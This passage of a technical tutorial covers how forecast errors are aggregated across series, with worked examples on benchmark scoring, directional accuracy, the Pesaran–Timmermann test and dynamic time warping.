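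The bias towards the benchmark is a serious problem when comparing a mean MASE with 1, but it matters much less when ranking X against Y. Both mean MASEs use the same scales as denominators, so the comparison treats X and Y symmetrically. Small scales are a problem in both uses, because each series is weighted in proportion to $1/Q_i$, which has no upper limit.

The arithmetic mean also has advantages. If a firm's loss on each product grows in proportion to the scaled error, it loses 31.7 units with X and 22.1 with Y. It should choose Y, and the geometric mean would mislead it. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a mean that reacts to outliers also reveals them, while medians and geometric means can hide a method's failure on a few series. They cite Ivan Svetunkov's recommendation to summarize the same errors in several ways. The geometric mean is also awkward for the slow-selling products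 that prompted the argument, because a forecast of zero for a product that sells nothing during the test has an MAE of zero.

The decision depends mostly on why the 30 and the 20 are so large. They should count if they reflect large misses that would cost money, but if they come from a scale near zero, the arithmetic mean reflects that scale rather than the size of the misses.

### Ranks and win rates

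Ranking the methods on each series removes the influence of extreme scores because it ignores the size of every difference. Y beats X on the third series with a score of 20 against 30, but the ranks would be the same if the scores were 20 and 20.1, or 20 and 20 million. A method that wins narrowly on most series can therefore get an excellent average rank even if it fails completely on the rest.

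An average rank also depends on which other methods are in the test. Suppose someone adds method Z, with scores of 1.2, 1.3 and 25. Z is worse than Y on every series, but it beats X on the third and pushes X down to third place there, so X and Y now tie at an average rank of 1.67. Adding a fourth method with scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 28, also worse than Y on every series, changes X's average rank to 2.00, while Y's stays at 1.67. Y now leads, although no forecast by X or Y has changed. A leaderboard that accepts new entries every month can therefore reorder its older ones.

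The win rate of X over Y is 67% no matter how many other methods are compared. Without ties, a method's average rank equals 1 plus the sum of its loss rates against each of the other methods. But pairwise win rates may not produce a consistent ranking. If A, B and C finish in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB on three series, then A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

### How benchmarks combine their scores

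The organizers of the M4 competition averaged over series before taking ratios. They compared each method with Naive2, which removes any detected seasonality, repeats the last value and restores the seasonal pattern. Their overall weighted average (OWA) is

$$\mathrm{OWA}_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\mathrm{sMAPE}}_j}{\overline{\mathrm{sMAPE}}_{\mathrm{Naive2}}} + \frac{\overline{\mathrm{MASE}}_j}{\overline{\mathrm{MASE}}_{\mathrm{Naive2}}}\right),$$

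where the bars mark arithmetic means over all series. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* reports the figures for 2,400 of the competition's monthly series. The winning method, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had a mean MASE of 0.870 against 0.999 for Naive2, and a mean sMAPE of 15.7% against 18.6%, which gives an OWA of 0.858.

Half of the OWA score comes from sMAPE, which can decide how methods rank. ARIMA and TBATS (an exponential smoothing model for complicated seasonal patterns) had nearly equal mean MASEs on the same series, 0.897 and 0.899, but TBATS had the better OWA, 0.898 against 0.914, because its sMAPE was lower. The organizers excluded intermittent series and added a constant to series with low values so that no value fell below 10. This avoided the worst failures of sMAPE, but the constant also changes every percentage error in those series.

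Newer benchmarks mostly take ratios first. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) contains 97 tasks from 23 datasets, where a task is a dataset at one sampling frequency with one forecast horizon. As *t0* (2026), a paper on a time-series foundation model, sets out, the procedure has three steps:

1. Average the MASE over the series and test windows in a task.
2. Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's average on the same task.
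3. Take the geometric mean of the 97 ratios.

*GIFT-Eval* also lists average ranks for each dataset.

Averaging within a task is still arithmetic, so one unusual series can distort its task, and the scale no longer cancels. How the benchmark's builders group series into tasks therefore affects the result. With Y as the reference, X scores 0.994 if the three series are separate tasks, but 10.57/7.37 = 1.43 if they form one task.

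*fev-bench* reports skill over the seasonal naive forecast for both single-value forecasts and forecast distributions. It also gives win rates and skill scores for every pair of models, with 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which recomputes the scores on many random resamples of the results. A difference in skill is in percentage points of the reference's error. For example, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a general model for tabular data, gives that model a lead of 1.1 points over an earlier version specialized for time series. Its typical error is therefore lower by 1.1% of the seasonal naive error, which is more than 1.1% of the earlier model's own error if the earlier model beats the seasonal naive forecast.

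### Tasks or series

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the unit of averaging matters. Their benchmark, TIME, has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, 98 tasks and 12 foundation models. At the task level they followed GIFT-Eval's procedure. They also computed the ratio to the seasonal naive forecast separately for each variate (a single measured variable, such as the temperature at one station) and took geometric means over groups of variates with similar patterns. This changed the rankings. Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, came fourth over all tasks, but sixth among variates whose statistical behaviour is stable over time and third among the remaining 16.6% of variates.

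Averaging the published scores for stable and unstable variates, weighted by the size of each group, gives an approximate score over all variates. The table compares it with the task-level score for nine of the twelve models, with each model's rank among the twelve in brackets.

| Model | Geometric mean over tasks | Geometric mean over variates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.662 (1) | 0.607 (1) |
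| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.669 (2) | 0.624 (2) |
| TiRex | 0.683 (3) | 0.649 (4) |
| Toto | 0.698 (4) | 0.660 (5) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 (5) | 0.648 (3) |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.718 (6) | 0.664 (6) |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.733 (7) | 0.695 (8) |
| Kairos | 0.739 (8) | 0.699 (9) |
| Sundial | 0.758 (9) | 0.676 (7) |

The top two keep their places, while Moirai 2.0 rises from fifth to third and Sundial from ninth to seventh. The gap between Moirai 2.0 and TiRex is far too small to be meaningful, but Sundial's move is larger.

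The composition of TIME probably explains much of this. Three datasets of processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud contain about 70% of the variates but supply only 3 of the 98 tasks. Australian ocean-monitoring stations account for about 9% of the variates but 39 of the tasks, because the same kind of measurement at different sampling intervals counts as separate datasets, each with three horizons. The ranking over variates therefore largely reflects performance on cloud servers, while the ranking over tasks depends heavily on performance on sea temperature and currents. Qiao and colleagues leave open which level is right. The choice is easier for someone who forecasts server loads than for someone who wants a general-purpose model.

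### One hydro series in forty-seven

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found by accident how much a single series can affect an average. To test whether foundation models do well only because they have already seen the public test data, they set every forecast origin at 1 January 2026 and evaluated thirteen methods on later data. Four methods were classical, three were trained on each dataset and six were pretrained. The data came from five domains, with Wikipedia page views at three frequencies, giving seven groups.

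The electricity group came from the Danish grid and included a series for hydroelectric generation in an area with essentially no hydroelectric plants. Every value was zero except for one reading of 0.000001, so the scale was about $10^{-9}$. Two neural networks forecast a small positive amount instead of zero. Their MASE on that series was about $4\times10^8$ and $6\times10^7$, although their average errors were only about 0.4 and 0.06 in the units of the data. This one series out of 47 raised their mean MASE for the group to the order of a million. The conclusion from average ranks was the same with or without it.

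Ranks are robust here because one of the 47 series can change a method's average rank among thirteen methods by at most 12/47, or about 0.26. A geometric mean would have been affected more than its reputation suggests. A factor of $4\times10^8$ on one series multiplies the geometric mean by 1.52, and capping the ratio at 100 would reduce that to 1.10.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then excluded every series with fewer than three distinct values in its input window, which removed only this series. Requiring a minimum ratio of scale to average value would not have excluded it, because its scale, though tiny, is about twice its average value.

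Some extreme values, however, reflect real forecasting failures. In the same study, automatic exponential smoothing produced losses of about $10^{14}$ for its forecast distributions on two of the Wikipedia groups. The fitted models diverged on page views that jump by an order of magnitude overnight, and some forecasts were negative. Averaging ranks would treat this failure the same as finishing last by a small margin.

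The table gives the results after the exclusion. The last column shows the method with the lowest average rank over the series in the group.

| Group | Series | Best classical method (mean MASE) | Best pretrained model (mean MASE) | Lowest average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | ARIMA (0.928) | TimesFM-3 (0.689) | TimesFM-3 |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | Theta (1.499) | TimesFM-3 (1.073) | TimesFM-3 |
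| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | Theta (0.746) | Chronos-2 (0.620) | Moirai 2.0 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | ARIMA (1.191) | Chronos-2 (1.043) | Chronos-2 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | ARIMA (1.024) | Chronos-2 (0.895) | TimesFM-3 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | Theta (1.045) | Chronos-2 (1.155) | Theta |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | Seasonal naive (2.405) | Chronos-2 (2.390) | TimesFM 2.5 |

Even without the hydro series, mean MASE and average rank put different methods first in three of the seven groups, though the differences at the top are small in all three. On exchange rates, a test of the ranks found no difference among the thirteen methods, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five groups won by pretrained models, one lost to the classical Theta method and one undecided. Because there are only 46 electricity series and a single forecast origin, they read the Theta result as a lack of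 evidence for the pretrained models, not as proof that they are worse.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the noisiness of the series explained where pretrained models gain most. The training data was a better explanation. Google trained TimesFM mostly on Wikipedia page views up to late 2023. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 better elsewhere. The effect is modest, and they describe it as an association. They also claim that every pretrained model came out before the test period, which is wrong for TimesFM-3, released by Google in August 2026. However, the older TimesFM 2.5 scored almost the same on Wikipedia, with 0.695 against 0.689 on the daily series.

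The TimesFM models' familiarity with Wikipedia data is another reason the unit of averaging matters. Wikipedia accounts for 1,500 of the study's 2,254 series, three of its seven groups and one of its five domains. It would therefore get two thirds of the weight in an average over series, but one fifth in an average over domains.

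## Scoring the direction of change

Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of steps at which a forecast gets the sign of the change right. It has no units and lies between 0 and 1, so one odd series, like the hydro series in the Danish data, cannot dominate an average. However, it ignores the size of the errors.

Forecasters use directional accuracy because some decisions depend mainly on direction. A futures trader has to buy or sell, and a central bank may want to know whether inflation will rise before it asks by how much. Cook's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives economics teachers an extreme example. A variable rises by 0.5 every period. Forecast A predicts a fall of 0.5 and forecast B a rise of 100.5. A's error is 1 and B's is 100, so A scores better on the usual error measures, but a trader who follows A loses money every time.

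### Change from what?

A direction needs a reference point, and there are three common choices:

- **Path direction** compares each forecast with the forecast before it, and each actual value with the actual value before it.
- **One-step direction** compares both the forecast and the actual value with the previous actual value.
- **Origin direction** compares both with the last value known at the forecast origin.

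The table shows all three for the running example, where the last training value is 10. A zero means no change and counts as a miss.

| Definition | Sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Actual | | + | + | − | − | − | |
| | Flat | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| | Late | | + | + | + | − | − | 4 of 5 |
| | High | | + | + | − | − | − | 5 of 5 |
| One-step | Actual | + | + | + | − | − | − | |
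| | Flat | + | + | − | − | − | + | 4 of 6 |
| | Late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| | High | + | + | + | − | + | + | 4 of 6 |
| Origin | Actual | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | |
| | Flat | + | + | + | + | + | + | 5 of 6 |
| | Late | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | 4 of 6 |
| | High | + | + | + | + | + | + | 5 of 6 |

The late forecast scores 80% on path direction and 0% on one-step direction. It is a one-step naive forecast, so it predicts no change at every step, and zero is a fair score for its directional skill. It scores well on path direction because it repeats each rise and fall one step later, which is right whenever the series keeps moving the same way. On a series that alternates between up and down, it would score zero on path direction too.

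One-step direction therefore suits one-step forecasts, because the forecaster knows the previous actual value when making them. *On options-driven realized volatility forecasting* (Fan, Wang and Ye, 2026) uses it for next-day forecasts of how much the S&P 500 share index will fluctuate.

Comparing each forecast with the previous actual value makes little sense for forecasts several steps ahead. The flat forecast of 13 gets credit at step 4, where the series falls from 20 to 14, because 13 is less than 20. But the 20 was unknown at the forecast origin, and a constant forecast does not predict a fall.

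For multi-step forecasts, the choice between path direction and origin direction depends on the use. Path direction measures whether the forecast rises and falls at the right times. A constant bias doesn't affect it, so the high forecast gets a perfect score. Origin direction suits a decision that someone makes once and then holds, such as buying a share to sell at the end of the quarter. The peak in the example has little effect on this score, because all the values except the last lie above 10.

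Implementations of path direction differ at the first step, which has no earlier forecast. yohou's *MeanDirectionalAccuracy* omits that step. *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics* (Perciavalle, Gallo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the first forecast with the last observed value. This rule would give the flat forecast 1 of 6, the late one 4 of 6 and the high one 6 of 6.

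### Ties and flat forecasts

Counting a tie as a miss is only one convention. The fabletools package for R, in *R/accuracy.R*, counts a step as right if both changes are zero and as wrong if only one is. *Directional Metrics*, in the Python package datascienceutils, excludes ties by default and lets the user supply the reference values.

Excluding steps with zero change can greatly affect a score. If we drop every step of the example where either change is zero, the flat forecast has no path direction score and the late forecast has no one-step direction score, while all three forecasts score 100% on origin direction.

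Ties, where the actual or forecast change is exactly zero, matter most for flat forecasts and intermittent series. A spare part may sell nothing for months, so most of its actual changes are zero. A forecast that rises from 0.30 to 0.31 units in such a month counts as wrong, although the change it predicts is almost zero. A flat forecast can score exactly zero on a series that changes every period, which may explain a zero in a published table.

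Some researchers add a third category for small changes. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, calls a return "flat" if it is within half a percentage point of zero. This keeps trivial changes from counting as rises or falls, but the score depends on the threshold. A random guess among three equally common categories is right a third of the time, instead of half the time with two.

### The base rate

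People tend to compare directional accuracy with a coin flip. That is a poor comparison for a series that mostly rises, because the rule "always up" scores as high as the share of rises, known as the base rate. Share prices have this property over long horizons. If daily returns are independent and normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a rise over $h$ days is

$$P(\text{rise}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{h}\right),$$

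where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 4% of the standard deviation, the chance is 52% over one day and 67% over 128 days.

Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, fell into this trap and then wrote it up. An early version of the project had fine-tuned TimesFM, Google's foundation model, on share prices and seemed to predict direction about 80% of the time. The exact figure was 77.8%, from only about 45 test windows. Cheung rebuilt those conditions with a model trained on the rising market since 2014, then tested it from 2024 to 2026 on shares it had not seen in training:

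| Horizon (trading days) | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 68.4% | 62.9% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.9% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| Excess accuracy | −12.5 | −10.3 | −10.6 | −7.8 |

Excess accuracy is the model's accuracy minus that of always-up, which ignores the data and predicts a rise every time, on the same windows. It is measured in percentage points. For example, a model with 62.6% accuracy has an excess accuracy of −7.8 points on windows where always-up scores 70.4%.

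Cheung then ran a fairer test on the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500, with three successive training and test periods. The excess accuracy of a single fine-tuned model ranged from −8.1 to +6.1 points over seven horizons, and every interval included zero. Unadapted TimesFM was less accurate than always-up at every horizon on both indices. Cheung acknowledges that there are too few independent windows at 128 days for a significance test. The data also include only companies in the indices today, so they omit firms that collapsed, which makes always-up look better than it would have to an investor at the time.

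The base rate also changes over time. Ramdowar's data cover four overlapping three-month periods in 2026, in which the always-up forecast was right in 52%, 52%, 60% and 39% of cases. A tester who picks the more common direction after seeing the test data uses information that no forecaster had, and fixing the rule beforehand avoids this.

One-step directional accuracy can be misleading even without a rising market. Suppose a series is pure noise around a fixed level, and the forecast is always the median. The forecast then implies a fall after every high value and a rise after every low one. It is wrong only if the next value is on the same side of the median and further out, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gets the direction right 75% of the time. This advantage shrinks if successive values are positively correlated. For normal data with a correlation of 0.7 between successive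 values that decays geometrically at longer lags, always predicting a partial return to the average is right about 63% of the time.

Market volatility also tends to return to its average, so the results of Fan and colleagues need this kind of baseline. Their standard model got the direction right on 68.0% of days in the first half of 2020, and adding a volatility estimate derived from option prices raised this to 73.6%. Reversion alone may explain a good part of the 68%. The improvement is more informative, but over about 125 trading days it amounts to 92 correct days instead of 85.

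### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test that allows for the base rate. It compares the share of correct directions with the share we would expect if the forecasts and the outcomes were unrelated. Suppose a forecaster predicts the direction of 100 monthly changes, with these results:

| | Actual rise | Actual fall | Total |
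|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rise | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Forecast fall | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The calculation, following the formulas in the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, goes like this:

1. The share of correct directions is $\hat p = (60+10)/100 = 0.70$.
2. The share of rises is $\hat p_y = 0.70$ among the outcomes and $\hat p_z = 0.80$ among the forecasts.
3. If the two were unrelated, the expected share correct would be $\hat p_* = 0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.62$.
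4. The variance of the difference $\hat p - \hat p_*$ is $\hat v - \hat w$. The first part is $\hat v = \hat p_*(1-\hat p_*)/n = 0.002356$. For the second, let $q_y = \hat p_y(1-\hat p_y) = 0.21$ and $q_z = \hat p_z(1-\hat p_z) = 0.16$. Then $\hat w = (q_y + q_z - 8\,q_y q_z)/n = 0.001012$.
5. The test statistic is $S_n = (0.70-0.62)/\sqrt{0.001344} = 2.18$.

If a forecaster has no directional skill, $S_n$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value of 2.18 or more would occur about 1.5% of the time. If the forecaster had instead predicted 56 rises and 6 falls correctly, it would have been right 62% of the time and $S_n$ would have been exactly zero.

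With only two directions, the variance in step 4 equals $4\hat p_y(1-\hat p_y)\hat p_z(1-\hat p_z)/n$, so $S_n$ is $\sqrt{n}$ times the correlation between the two sequences of rises and falls. Here the correlation is 0.218 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 10. The square of $S_n$ is the ordinary chi-squared statistic for the table. Pesaran and Timmermann's version also covers tables with more categories, such as rise, flat and fall, where the null hypothesis is weaker than full independence.

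The forecaster in the example is right 70% of the time, the same as always-up, so the forecaster's excess accuracy is zero. The test still finds skill at the usual 5% level because the forecasts carry some information. Falls follow 10 of the 20 forecasts of a fall but make up only 30 of the 100 outcomes overall. Even when the forecaster predicts a fall, however, a rise is equally likely, so predicting a fall doesn't increase the expected number of correct forecasts. The test can therefore detect a relationship between forecasts and outcomes that is too weak to improve on the constant rule.

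Software versions of the test differ slightly. Python code posted by vpekar subtracts a small variance term, $4\hat p_y(1-\hat p_y)\hat p_z(1-\hat p_z)/n^2$, that the statsmodels formula leaves out. Including it multiplies $S_n$ by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, a negligible change for 100 observations. In the code's example, which has 15 values and 11 correct directions, $S_n$ is 1.97 with the term and 1.90 without it. The two-sided p-values are 0.049 and 0.057, so the result is significant at the 5% level only when the term is included.

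The extra term also explains a puzzling number in Cook, who generated two artificial forecasts of the same 100 values. The first had a mean squared error of 11 and an $S_n$ of 0.75, and the second had a mean squared error of 44,558 and an $S_n$ of 10.05. With the extra term, 10.05 is the largest $S_n$ possible for 100 observations, so the second forecast must have had every direction right.

The statsmodels version of the test counts a value as a rise only if it is above zero, so users have to pass in changes, not prices, and a change of exactly zero counts as a fall. According to the documentation for *dac_test* in the R package tstests, the test also cannot handle a constant direction, because if the direction is always up, the calculation divides zero by zero.

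It also assumes that the observations are independent. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, found by simulation that this test and its common alternatives reject the null hypothesis far too often when successive observations are correlated, and they proposed a bootstrap remedy. Overlapping windows cause this correlation. If someone scores a 128-day forecast every day, each outcome shares 127 days with the next. Stocks that rise and fall together cause a similar problem across series, so five hundred stocks in one quarter provide much less evidence than five hundred separate quarters.

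### When direction and error disagree

Four studies from 2026 report directional accuracy beside an error measure, and the two often point different ways.

Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, trained nine neural networks to forecast the hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four share indices, 4 and 24 hours ahead. The study used 270 runs to tune the networks' settings and 648 final runs, with three random starting points for each combination of network, asset and horizon. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and 33 of the 36 pairwise differences in RMSE between networks were statistically significant. Mean directional accuracy was 50.08%.

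One network can have reliably smaller errors than another even if together they predict the direction of change no better than a coin toss. The ranking probably reflects how closely each network approaches the naive forecast, which was not among the nine methods. On a random walk, the naive forecast's RMSE over the first 24 steps is $\sqrt{12.5/2.5} = \sqrt{5}$ times its RMSE over the first 4, an increase of 124%. The best networks' errors grew almost exactly as much. ModernTCN's RMSE rose by 121% on Bitcoin, 121% on the euro–dollar rate and 122% on the Dow Jones index. PatchTST, the runner-up, had increases of 122%, 125% and 123%.

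Perciavalle and colleagues also obtained a score of about 50% for a good forecast. They simulated a chain of ten qubits from 500 different starting states and tracked 55 measurable quantities over 800 time steps. They trained DLinear, a simple linear model, and a Transformer, a much more flexible neural network, on 400 of these simulations, then used both to forecast the last 300 steps of the other 100. DLinear's MAE was low for all starting states, but its directional accuracy was close to 50%. After the researchers smoothed its forecasts over 20 to 60 steps, its directional accuracy rose above 90% for a large share of the starting states. The original forecasts had followed the true curves closely, but tiny, rapid fluctuations kept reversing their direction from one step to the next.

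This happens easily when the data are finely sampled. Suppose the true series changes by 1 per step and the forecast errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast then moves in the right direction with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%. If we sample the same curve ten times as often, the true change per step is only 0.1, and the probability drops to 53% although the errors are no larger. Both models were trained with a penalty for wrong directions, but DLinear still had this problem.

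The Transformer failed differently. For some starting states, its directional accuracy was low, smoothing hardly helped, and its MAE was also high, so it had missed the underlying movement. Perciavalle and colleagues call high directional accuracy necessary, though not sufficient, for an accurate reconstruction, but their DLinear results show that a forecast can have small errors even when its directional accuracy is low. Interpreting a score near 50% therefore requires checking the errors, or smoothing the forecast and scoring it again.

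Wang, Nan and Li (2026), in *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?*, studied whether language and time-series models forecast better when they can read a relevant text, such as a weather report. They paired 1,762 texts with windows of weather, financial and Wikipedia data and asked ten models, without further training, to forecast the next 12 values from the previous 96. For directional accuracy, they compare the average of the 12 forecasts with the average of the last 12 known values and classify the change as up, down or stable. They report MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast, as a geometric mean over variables.

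The interesting cases are the 414 in which the text pointed against the recent trend. With the text, directional accuracy rose for seven of the ten models, but MASE improved for only four. The table shows four of the ten:

| Model | MASE without text | MASE with text | DA without text | DA with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.6432 | 0.6366 | 61.11% | 58.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.7141 | 0.6924 | 56.28% | 60.87% |
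| Qwen3-8B | 0.8569 | 1.0759 | 46.14% | 54.35% |
| TimeOmni-1-7B | 0.8105 | 0.8477 | 41.30% | 48.55% |

Qwen3-8B gained eight points of directional accuracy while its error grew by a quarter. Wang and colleagues traced most of the added error to the largest revisions. A model that reads about arriving arctic air may correctly change its forecast from warming to cooling but predict far too steep a drop, which directional accuracy does not penalize. When they limited the size of the revisions, four models beat their own forecasts both with and without text. MASE fell by 4.5% to 22%, and directional accuracy rose by 3% to 9.7%. The two measures were useful together here because better direction with worse error pointed to overshooting.

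The last study combines several forecasts into one direction. Ramdowar, whose company sells AI-written investment research, tested whether seven AI "advisers" are more reliable when they agree. The advisers were the same family of Gemini models with different instructions, and together they made 928 three-month forecasts for 232 assets. When at least six of the seven predicted the same direction, the direction of their average forecast was right 53.21% of the time, compared with 44.11% otherwise. This 9.1-point gap makes agreement look like a useful sign of confidence.

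Ramdowar then scored the majority vote instead of the average. Accuracy stayed at 53.21% when agreement was high but rose to 54.27% when agreement was low, so the gap reversed slightly, to −1.1 points with an interval from −7.5 to +5.3.

The average and the vote can differ because large forecasts have more influence on an average. If four advisers predict +2% and three predict −5%, the vote is up and the average is −1%. The "flat" category probably matters even more. The average and the vote differed in 108 cases, all with low agreement, and the vote was right in about 50 more of them than the average. A vote is unlikely to predict markets that well. Many of the averages probably fell within half a point of zero because the forecasts cancelled out, and the scoring then treated them as predictions of "flat", which is rarely right for a three-month return. The apparent value of agreement would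 then come mostly from the half-point threshold.

Over all 928 cases, the average forecast got the direction right 48.38% of the time, compared with 50.75% for always predicting a rise. Its MAE was also slightly worse than that of a no-change forecast, at 15.15 against 14.99 percentage points, but the difference is well within the noise.

### Large moves and small ones

The strongest argument for directional accuracy comes from a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner, cited by Cook, which found that the profits from economic forecasts were more closely related to directional accuracy than to the usual error measures. But profit also depends on the size of the moves. A trader who is right about nine price changes of 1 and wrong about one change of 10 has a directional accuracy of 90% and still loses money.

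Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, therefore argue that a measure of economic value has to account for both the sign and the size of the actual change. The simplest such measure is the mean directional value (MDV), one of the functions in *R/accuracy.R*:

$$\mathrm{MDV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\,|y_t - y_{t-1}| ,$$

where $d_t$ is 1 if the one-step direction is right and −1 if it is wrong. If $y$ is a price, this is the average profit per step, before costs, of buying one unit whenever the forecast is above the current price and selling one whenever it is below.

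In the running example, the flat and high forecasts both get 4 of 6 one-step directions right. The flat forecast is wrong about the jump from 14 to 20 and the last change of 2, so its MDV is (12 − 8)/6 = 0.67. The high forecast is wrong only about the last two changes, of 2 each, so its MDV is (16 − 4)/6 = 2.00. A perfect record would give 3.33. (The R function starts from the second test value, because it sees no earlier one, and returns 0.4 and 2.0.)

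The late forecast gets −3.33, the score for predicting the wrong direction every time, although a trader who expects no change would not trade. Setting $d_t$ to zero when the forecast is for no change would fix this.

The MDV is in the units of the data, so we cannot average it over different series. The same file has a percentage version, which divides each change by the value after the change instead of the value before it, so a rise from 10 to 12 counts as 16.7% rather than the usual 20%. We can also divide the MDV by the mean absolute change, which gives a ratio between −1 and 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.2 for the flat forecast and 0.6 for the high one. If all moves are the same size, it equals twice the directional accuracy, minus 1.

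The formula ignores the size of the forecast, so a very large forecast in the wrong direction does no more harm than a small one would. Blaskowitz and Herwartz count this as an advantage over squared errors. But the formula includes the size of the actual changes, so a few days with large changes can determine the result, just as a few extreme series can determine an arithmetic mean of the MASE.

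Weighting by size does not remove the base-rate problem either. In a rising market, always predicting a rise gives a positive MDV equal to the average rise. The tstests package includes a 2005 test by Anatolyev and Gerko that checks whether the trading profit exceeds what an unskilled forecast would earn. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) proposes another test for people who receive only a predicted direction but care about the return.

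## Comparing shapes with dynamic time warping

The MAE and directional accuracy both compare two curves one step at a time, so if a forecast puts a peak an hour late, they count one miss at the hour of the real peak and another at the hour of the predicted one. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead stretches time in both curves to line them up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. A lower total, called the DTW distance, means a closer match.

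Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition. People speak at uneven speeds, so two recordings of the same word rarely line up, and speeding up or slowing down a whole recording doesn't fix that. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, let the time axis stretch by different amounts at different moments. They tested versions of the method on ten men saying the ten Japanese digits, and the best version made at most about two thirds as many errors as the best earlier algorithm.

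### Filling in the table

To compare the late forecast with the actual values, we draw a table with the six actual values as rows and the six forecast values as columns. The local cost of each cell is the absolute difference between its actual value and its forecast value. A warping path runs from the top left cell to the bottom right cell, and each step moves one cell down, right, or diagonally down and right. The path therefore never goes back in time or skips a value, but it may pair one value with several.

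The DTW distance is the total local cost of the cheapest path. A table of six by six cells has 1,683 possible paths, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the series. Fortunately we don't have to try them all. The cheapest way to reach a cell must come through one of the three cells before it, so the accumulated cost $D(i,j)$ of pairing actual value $i$ with forecast value $j$ is

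$$D(i,j) = |y_i - \hat{y}_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1)\} .$$

The first cell contains just its local cost, and cells in the first row and first column have only one possible predecessor. Here are the accumulated costs for the late forecast, with the cheapest path in bold:

| Actual (down), late forecast (across) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | **2** | **2** | 4 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
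| 14 | 6 | 4 | **2** | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | **2** | 8 | 16 |
| 14 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 8 | **2** | 4 |
| 12 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 4 | **2** |
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 8 | **4** |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 4. To find the path, we start there and repeatedly step back to the smallest of the three preceding cells. From 4 we go up to 2, then diagonally four times, then left to the first cell. Along the diagonal, the path pairs each actual value with the forecast value one column further on, so 12, 14, 20, 14 and 12 are all matched exactly and add nothing to the distance.

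The whole distance comes from the two ends, because the path has to pair the first values (12 with 10) and the last values (10 with 12), and each pair adds 2. Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, show the same effect with a small artificial series. When they shifted it by one step but kept its first and last values in place, the distance was zero. They therefore advise cutting long records at quiet moments, because an event that straddles the cut can distort the score.

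The flat forecast is 13 in every column, so pairing an actual value with a different column doesn't change the error, and the distance equals the total absolute error, 1 + 1 + 7 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 14. The same holds for any constant forecast. Warping lowers the high forecast's total only from 24 to 22, but it lowers the late forecast's from 20 to 4, so the late forecast now ranks first, followed by flat and then high. A DTW distance can never exceed the total absolute error, since the straight diagonal is always one of the permitted paths.

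Filling in the table takes one small calculation per cell, so the work grows with the square of the horizon. The table here has 36 cells, and a horizon of 720 steps needs 518,400. The extra time rarely matters when scoring a few hundred forecasts, but it does when a program needs millions of distances. *SteerCast* (2026) used DTW to search past data for stretches resembling the present one. On one electricity dataset, the run took 52 minutes with DTW and 2 minutes with straight-line distances between compressed versions of the series, and the forecasts were equally accurate.

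### Settings that change the distance

Papers often use "DTW" for slightly different quantities. Many programs square the differences instead of taking absolute values. The distances then become 8 for the late forecast, 62 for the flat one and 68 for the high one, so the flat forecast no longer scores much better than the high one. Some programs also take the square root of the sum at the end.

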